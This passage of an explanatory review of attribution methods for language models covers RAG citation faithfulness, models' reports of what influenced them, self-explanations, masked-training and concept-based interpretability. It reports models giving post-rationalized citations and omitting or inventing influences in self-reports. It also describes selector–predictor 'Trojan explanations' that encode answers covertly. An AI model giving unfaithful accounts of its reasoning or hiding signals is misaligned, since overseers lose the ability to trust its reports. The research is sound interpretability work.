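| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| The model itself, when asked | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Word matching | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

ESCI beat random selection and word matching but did slightly worse than LIME on both models. With a measure of sentence similarity, its result fell to 0.023 for both models, compared with about 0.30 for LIME. Rezaee and colleagues write that ESCI exceeds the models' own explanations, but in the table it does so only for Llama.

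ESCI learns which sentences usually go together, and it doesn't test whether this answer would change if a sentence were removed from the input. In one example, the user asks why people say "half a dozen" and adds "Explain like I'm five". The response mentions a box of cookies. ESCI gave 0.82 of the relevance to "Explain like I'm five", while GPT-4o-Mini gave that sentence none. ESCI's score is reasonable, since the instruction could explain the cookies, but only running the model again without the instruction would show whether the response depended on it.

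What a user can do depends on the access available:

| Access | Methods that work |
|---|---|
| Weights and internal values | Integrated gradients, LRP, attention weights |
| Probabilities of chosen tokens | ContextCite, MExGen with probabilities |
| Text only | MExGen with text comparison, the text-only version of LIME, ESCI, asking the model, removing a source and asking the question again |

A user with more access can also use the methods in the rows below.

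### Citations that support a claim and citations that name its source

Many systems find documents, add them to the prompt and let the model cite them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful if the document also causally affected the statement.

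Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and one of the documents reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin". If the model takes the answer from this document and cites it, the citation is correct and faithful. If the model answers from its training and then matches the answer to the document, the same citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The two answers look identical, so a reader can't distinguish them by opening the document. Some systems write the answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards, so their citations can't show where the answer came from, even if they are correct.

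Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents. They took short statements that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added the bare words to other documents. The model then answered the question again:

| Document that received the words | How often the model cited it for the statement |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
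| A relevant document it had not cited | 57% |
| A document it had cited for something else | 55% |

The words alone gave no evidence for the claim, so the results suggest that the model often chooses citations by matching words. The model cited up to 57% of the altered documents. Wallat and colleagues describe this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, but the figure is not a share of all citations. Some of the relevant documents may also have partly supported the statement already. The experiment didn't remove the original sources, so it doesn't show how many answers depended on them.

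A reader checking a fact needs a document that supports it, while a developer tracing an error needs the document that caused it, which may not support the model's statement. Removing a document and asking the model again can show that the answer depended on it, but someone still has to read the document to see whether it supports the claim.

### Asking the model what it relied on

The simplest way to get an attribution is to ask the model for one. MExGen, like ESCI, has been compared with this approach. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to rank parts of an article by their importance to its summary. On one set of news articles, its ranking scored 13.5 in the removal test, compared with 13.5 to 14.1 for the three versions of MExGen. On another set, it scored 10.5, compared with 12.3 to 12.7. A smaller model, Granite-3.3-8B, scored only about half as high as MExGen when both the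 scores and the test used probabilities.

A ranking always puts something first, even if nothing in the prompt affected the answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether models name outside information when, and only when, it changed their answer. In the main test, a user asks a factual question and suggests an answer. The model replies and ends with a line naming what it relied on, or "none".

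To find out whether the suggestion mattered, the researchers asked the question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four reruns. They counted it as not influential if the model had rejected the suggestion, or if it gave the same answer in at least three reruns. They left out the cases in between. A model can then make an error of omission, by not naming an influential suggestion, or of false attribution, by naming one that wasn't influential.

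Nine of eleven frontier models named only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini named 71% of them, but also 65% of those that had no influence. GPT-5.5 named 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the others. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, ranged from 0.50, the score expected from guessing, to 0.66 across the eleven models.

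Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models with a method called CREDIT. They took each model's own responses and changed only the last line, so that it matched the result of the four runs. The error rates in the table are before and after this training:

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Omissions | False attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 to 0.86 | 100% to 14% | 1% to 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 to 0.90 | 19% to 6% | 21% to 14% |
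| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 0.60 to 0.87 | 66% to 7% | 14% to 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Llama 8B | 0.62 to 0.85 | 56% to 19% | 19% to 12% |

Part of this improvement is easy to achieve. A simple rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two agree scored 0.76 to 0.89, because models seldom give the suggested wrong answer on their own. A harder test uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, so the rule can't do better than chance. On that test, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77, so it learned more from the training than how to check whether the answer and the suggestion agree.

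Training the model's reasoning didn't have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in the reasoning it writes before its answer. Its balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer, the part the user sees. Telling the untrained model to name only information that had changed its answer raised balanced accuracy to just 0.51.

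The trained models also did better with some kinds of information that were not in their training. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for facts attached to a question as metadata, but barely changed for notes in the system prompt, from 0.62 to 0.63. Training on user suggestions alone lowered the model's score for reporting its use of tools from 0.72 to 0.53. When two pieces of information pointed to different answers, the trained Qwen models named another AI's answer in only 8% to 9% of the cases where that answer had influenced them.

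These tests count a suggestion as influential only if it changes the answer, not if it just makes the model more likely to give an answer it would have given anyway. "None" therefore doesn't mean that the model ignored the suggestion, and the trained models are sometimes wrong even by this narrower definition. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the models observe their own computation. A model could learn to predict when suggestions matter from other clues, such as how obscure the question is. For important decisions, they recommend checking the statement by rerunning the model without each piece of information.

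### Do a model's explanations help people predict it?

Models can also explain their answers in sentences. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether such explanations help people predict a model's answers. Twenty-eight people saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how it would answer a changed version of the question. For instance, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?". In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

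| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Accuracy rose by two percentage points, while confidence rose by more than a full point on a five-point scale. Across seven ways of changing the question, people's accuracy rose for five, stayed the same for one and fell for one, although Hong and Roth say that explanations consistently improve predictions. Some of the small overall gain could also come from considering the question a second time.

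Language models that did the same prediction task gained much more, about 30 percentage points on average for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Those gains are poor evidence about people, because the model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered.

The participants' comments suggest that people did well when an explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question, and had trouble when the new question changed a condition the explanation didn't mention. Some explanations also led people away from a correct prediction. In one, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that it would call police officers' work dangerous. The comparison sounded relevant but didn't determine GPT-4's next answer.

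## Can scores be made both readable and faithful?

Researchers have tried to make scores both readable and faithful by changing how a model learns, what input it uses or what receives a score. Some train a model on texts with words hidden, so that hiding a word no longer produces an unfamiliar input. Others make a model answer using only the words it has selected. A third approach scores internal concepts, such as "sports", to show what the model used as well as where it was in the input.

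### Training on hidden words

We learn little from removing a word from a text if the model was never trained to handle gaps. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues addressed this by replacing some words with a mask token during fine-tuning, the stage in which an existing model learns a particular task. The model then learns to handle gaps, so a user can mask a word in a new text and compare the outputs with and without the mask.

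Guide Labs, an AI company, used the same idea from the start of training for Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model it described in August 2026. Software masks a random share of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. When Guide Labs later trained the model to follow instructions, it masked tokens in the user's messages as well as in the answers, so that prompts with gaps would still resemble the model's training data.

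*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's paper on Steerling-8B, sets two conditions for faithful scores:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effect of an intervention, such as masking a word, to within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: the model's training included interventions of that kind.

Let Δ be the change in the target score that someone measures after an intervention, and let Δ̂ be the change that the relevance scores predict without running the model again. Agreement means that

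|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the tolerance. If "France" has a score of 3, for example, masking it should lower the target score by about 3. These conditions apply only to the interventions that someone has named. The same scores could predict the effect of masking "France" and fail to predict the effect of changing it to "Italy".

Masked training meets the validity condition for masking, but whether the computed scores match the effect of masking each token still needs testing. Guide Labs defines a token's score as the drop in the target score when the mask replaces that token, but computes it with integrated gradients, using the mask's embedding as the baseline. The published formula describes the path of one token from the mask to its actual value but doesn't specify whether the other tokens move too. If they stay fixed, completeness makes the score equal to the drop, but a single run with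 the token masked would give the same number. If all the tokens move together, as they usually do in this method, the scores can differ from the drops, as they did for x₁ · x₂ + x₁, where removal gave (8, 6) and integrated gradients gave (5, 3).

The path also includes vectors between a token and the mask. The model never receives these in training, only tokens or the mask, although the paper describes the path as a series of states the model was trained on.

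The evidence for the input scores is limited. The developer ran the paper's tests itself, and the paper's main text gives one example of the input scores but no measurement of how well they predict the effect of masking. Nguyen's integrated gradients scores for the same model were also not quite complete.

To a model trained on masked text, a mask also stands for an unknown word rather than an absent one, because every mask in training replaced a real word. If someone masks "not" in "not good", the model may predict that the hidden word is "not", or it may predict "very". Deleting the word would leave "good" and might produce a different output. Both experiments are reasonable, but only deletion tests how the model responds when the word is absent.

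### Two words that do the same job

Like occlusion, masking one token at a time misses evidence that appears twice. Take the review "a dull, lifeless film", and suppose that either adjective is enough to give "negative" a target score of 4, which falls to 0 only when both are masked. The table compares the actual drops with the drops that three sets of scores predict (all invented):

| Masked words | Actual drop | Scores of 0 and 0 | Scores of 2 and 2 | Scores of 1.33 and 1.33 |
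|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 |
| lifeless | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 |
| both | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.67 |

Masking one word at a time gives both words a score of 0, which is wrong for the pair, while the Shapley value gives them 2 each, which is wrong for each word alone.

No other pair of scores can predict all three drops either. The three errors, one for each word alone and one for the pair, always add up to at least 4, so the largest is at least 1.33. Masked training can't change this, because the problem comes from using one number per word.

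Steerling-8B often had many tokens masked at once during training, so a user can at least mask "dull" and "lifeless" together without giving the model an unfamiliar input. But the user has to think of trying this, because the zeros in the heat map don't indicate that the pair matters.

### What the training costs

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size. The table shows average benchmark results, in percent, before and after training to follow instructions:

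| Model | Base version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The paper puts Steerling-8B within about 10% of the other models on average. This is roughly true for the base versions, where the others average 57.8, but Steerling-8B scores about a quarter lower than the others' instruction versions, which average 45.4.

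The other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to interpretability. Guide Labs also trained smaller models with and without the part that handles concepts, and concluded that this part lowers performance slightly, by an amount that doesn't grow with model size. Those experiments don't isolate the effect of masked training, because both models in each pair were trained the same way.

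Too much masking clearly harmed the model. Late in the first stage of training, Steerling-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell about a quarter below its best. The researchers traced the drop to a masking schedule that by then hid most of each text. They then continued training from the same point in two short runs. The model scored 28.0% on MMLU when training masked around 80% of the tokens, and 41.6% when the masked share varied evenly between none and all.

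### Answering from selected words

In a select-then-predict model, the selector picks some words and the predictor answers from those alone, so the model produces its highlights without a separate attribution method. This seems useful for finding faults, because a developer can check whether a wrong answer came from picking the wrong words or from drawing the wrong conclusion from the right ones. The highlights show everything the predictor received, but the selector read the whole input, and a sentence it left out may still have influenced which words it picked. Someone disputing a decision therefore can't tell from the highlights alone that the model ignored an important sentence.

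Jacovi and Goldberg describe how the choice of which word to highlight can itself encode the answer. Suppose the selector highlights a word near the beginning of a review it classifies as positive, and a word near the end of one it classifies as negative. The predictor can then learn to use the word's position and ignore the word itself. A person looking for meaning in the word would find the choice baffling or, worse, mistake the word's meaning for the reason behind the prediction.

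A selector could also highlight commas for one class and full stops for another, or leave out all the evidence for every class but one, so that the predictor chooses that class by default. Jacovi and Goldberg call these "Trojan explanations". Nobody has to program them, because training rewards correct answers, and the selector and predictor can produce them by using a shared code.

They looked for such codes in three kinds of model. Lei and colleagues' model from 2016 and Bastings and colleagues' from 2019 train the selector and predictor together. A third, called FRESH, trains them one after the other. With only the positions of the highlights, Jacovi and Goldberg's separate classifier predicted each model's answer this often:

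| Model | Review sentences | News topics | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Lei and colleagues | 59.7% | 41.4% | 69.1% |
| Bastings and colleagues | 62.8% | 42.4% | no result |
| FRESH | 52.2% | 35.4% | 54.2% |

The positions revealed less about FRESH's answers on all three datasets, as one would expect if training the components together makes it easier for them to develop a code. But on news topics, the positions still predicted FRESH's answers well above chance. Some of these results may also arise without a code. If negative reviews tend to end with a complaint, a selector that just picks relevant words will highlight their last words more often.

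The researchers also tried to predict the answers from the highlighted text's length and its counts of capital letters and punctuation marks. For Lei and colleagues' model on news topics, the predictions were correct 46.8% of the time, compared with 41.4% when they used the same measurements of the full text. Selecting the text had made these measurements more informative about the answer, although few readers would think to check them.

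In the earlier film review, the selector passed "disappointed" to the predictor, although it had responded to "Iran". Suppose "disappointed" appears in 60 negative reviews and 40 positive ones, so that on its own it is weak evidence. If the selector has already identified the negative reviews from other words and highlights "disappointed" only in those, the predictor sees the word 60 times, always in a negative review. The word is then perfect evidence for the predictor, but only because the selector has already classified the reviews.

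Jacovi and Goldberg propose having the model predict first, then selecting words and checking that the model gives the same answer from those words alone. This order keeps the word selector from deciding the answer. Because the check requires the model to answer from only a few words, it would be more convincing with a model trained on masked texts. It would still show only that the selected words are enough to produce the answer, and other words may have been enough too.

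### Concepts instead of words

Scores for internal concepts could show what the model found in the places that a heat map marks. Steerling-8B has a layer just before its output that rewrites the model's internal vector as a sum:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, combines named concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". The second, û, combines unnamed concepts that the model learned by itself. The last, ε, is whatever remains. The output layer multiplies the sum of these three parts by a fixed set of weights for each possible token, so the token's raw score is also a sum, with one term for every concept.

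In an invented example, suppose the token "goal" has a raw score of 5.0, made up of 2.4 from the concept "football", 1.1 from "scoring", 1.0 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. Deleting the "football" term lowers the score by 2.4, so the breakdown exactly matches the effect of edits at this layer. A reader can't tell from the scores which words made "football" active, or what would happen if someone changed the concept in an earlier layer.

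Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 89% of the raw scores in the instruction version. This figure includes unnamed concepts, which outnumber named ones by about three to one. In the "goal" example, concepts would account for 90% of the score by the same measure, but only 70% would come from concepts with names a person could read. The company tried removing the remainder, which would have raised the figure to 100%, but kept it because the model became much less capable without it.

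### A concept needs a name

Concept scores are readable only if the concepts' names are right. Guide Labs set the names before training Steerling-8B. A language model tagged millions of passages, software grouped similar tags, and a language model named the groups, producing about 33,600 names for the content of texts. Another model then labeled the training data with these names, and Steerling-8B learned to activate each concept in the passages labeled with it.

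Mistakes can enter at each of these steps. A language model rated how well the assigned names fitted new passages, and the average rating was 2.94 out of 5. Separately, eight human annotators rated how well the names of 34 concepts fitted lists of words typical of the passages with those names. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people averaged 3.50, and names taken from similar but different concepts averaged 2.08 and 2.72. So the names generally fitted the labelled passages, but the annotators weren't judging what the trained model had learned.

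A concept inside the model can also carry more information than its name suggests. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a concept named "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its score would be faithful to the model's arithmetic and would correctly predict what happens when someone deletes the concept. But the name would mislead a reader about what the score means, because it leaves out gender.

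Most models have no built-in concepts, so researchers have to find them after training. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) divide the work into finding the concepts, scoring their importance and conveying what they mean. They call the last step an open question. Researchers may show the words that activate a concept most, ask people or a language model to name it, or choose the closest match from a prepared list. Choosing from a list can produce a wrong name, because one name will always be the closest even if none fits.

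Poché and colleagues test all three parts together by measuring simulatability. A simulator sees examples of a classifier's predictions with concept explanations, then predicts the classifier's answers on new texts without explanations. Some methods that did well on other measures gave less useful explanations in this test. The simulator was a language model, usually GPT-4o-mini. The researchers cite evidence that results from language models tend to match those from people, but Hong and Roth found that explanations helped language models far more than they helped people.

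### Testing scores for internal features

Sparse autoencoders are a popular way to find concepts in an existing model. They are networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Those texts show when the feature is active, but not how it affects the output.

Attribution methods might show which features matter. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, using GPT-2 Small and sentences from film reviews. They trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the features in one of GPT-2's layers to predict whether a sentence is positive. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output.

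To measure a feature's actual effect, they increased it inside GPT-2 and recorded how the raw score for "wonderful" changed relative to that for "awful". They did this for 116 features that the linear probe used and that were active often enough. The table shows the rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects, first ignoring signs and then including them. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

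| Probe | Scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input (all identical) | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Small network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Small network | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Small network | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The correlations for importance were below 0.3, which leaves most of the ranking unexplained, although Xie and Al-Moubayed call the agreement moderate. The linear probe's weights alone significantly predicted whether a feature would push GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful", but none of the attribution methods did.

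Averaging may be part of the reason. Suppose a feature is 0 in half of the sentences and 1 in the rest, and the linear probe gives it a weight of 2. If SHAP compares each sentence with the average value of 0.5, its scores are −1 and +1, which average to zero. But increasing the feature always raises the probe's output, as the positive weight predicts. Scores for individual sentences did predict direction better than averaged scores did, but their mean correlation with the effects of active features was only 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the small network.

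The test also compares two different models. SHAP explained the probe, but the measured effects came from GPT-2, and a probe can rely on features that GPT-2 barely uses when it chooses between the two words. The low correlations therefore show that a user can't assume scores for a probe describe the language model underneath, but they don't prove that SHAP misrepresented the probe.

In another test, the researchers added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence. They then checked whether the scores picked out the changed features, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The methods scored 0.792 after a clause was added and 0.520 after a word was deleted, so they were much better at detecting evidence that was present than evidence that was missing.

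### Naming the parts of a picture

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) combines concepts with heat maps for photographs. It can show one map for a bird's "yellow beak" and others for its other features, instead of a single map for the bird. Software first proposes visual features for each class and finds them in photographs. It then averages the classifier's internal values for image segments that show a feature and subtracts the average for segments that show other features. The resulting vector represents the concept.

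To make a map for a new photograph, the method finds where the classifier's internal values match this vector. It multiplies the match by relevance scores from LRP, so an area stands out only if the concept seems to be there and the area counted towards the class. Each concept k also gets a weight:

w = (p − p without k) / p

where p is the probability of the class. If blanking out the beak lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60, the weight is about 0.33. The final map adds up the concept maps in proportion to these weights.

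Elisha and colleagues report better results than existing methods on tests of faithfulness, location and concept quality. However, the weights depend on blanking out regions of the image, which gives the model unfamiliar inputs, and the maps work only for convolutional networks, not for image transformers. The concept name may also be wrong, because the method could find "yellow beak" in the right place even if the classifier were responding to the beak's shape. Changing the beak's colour in the photograph would help show whether the classifier relies on it.

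The method can also hide faults that a developer needs to see. It builds the final map from features that software associates with the class, and Elisha and colleagues suggest that human-like concepts may reduce the influence of background artefacts on explanations. If the classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, a faithful explanation has to show the snow. A list with "pointed ears" and "grey fur" but no "snow" would produce a map that looks more sensible but hides the classifier's reliance on snow.
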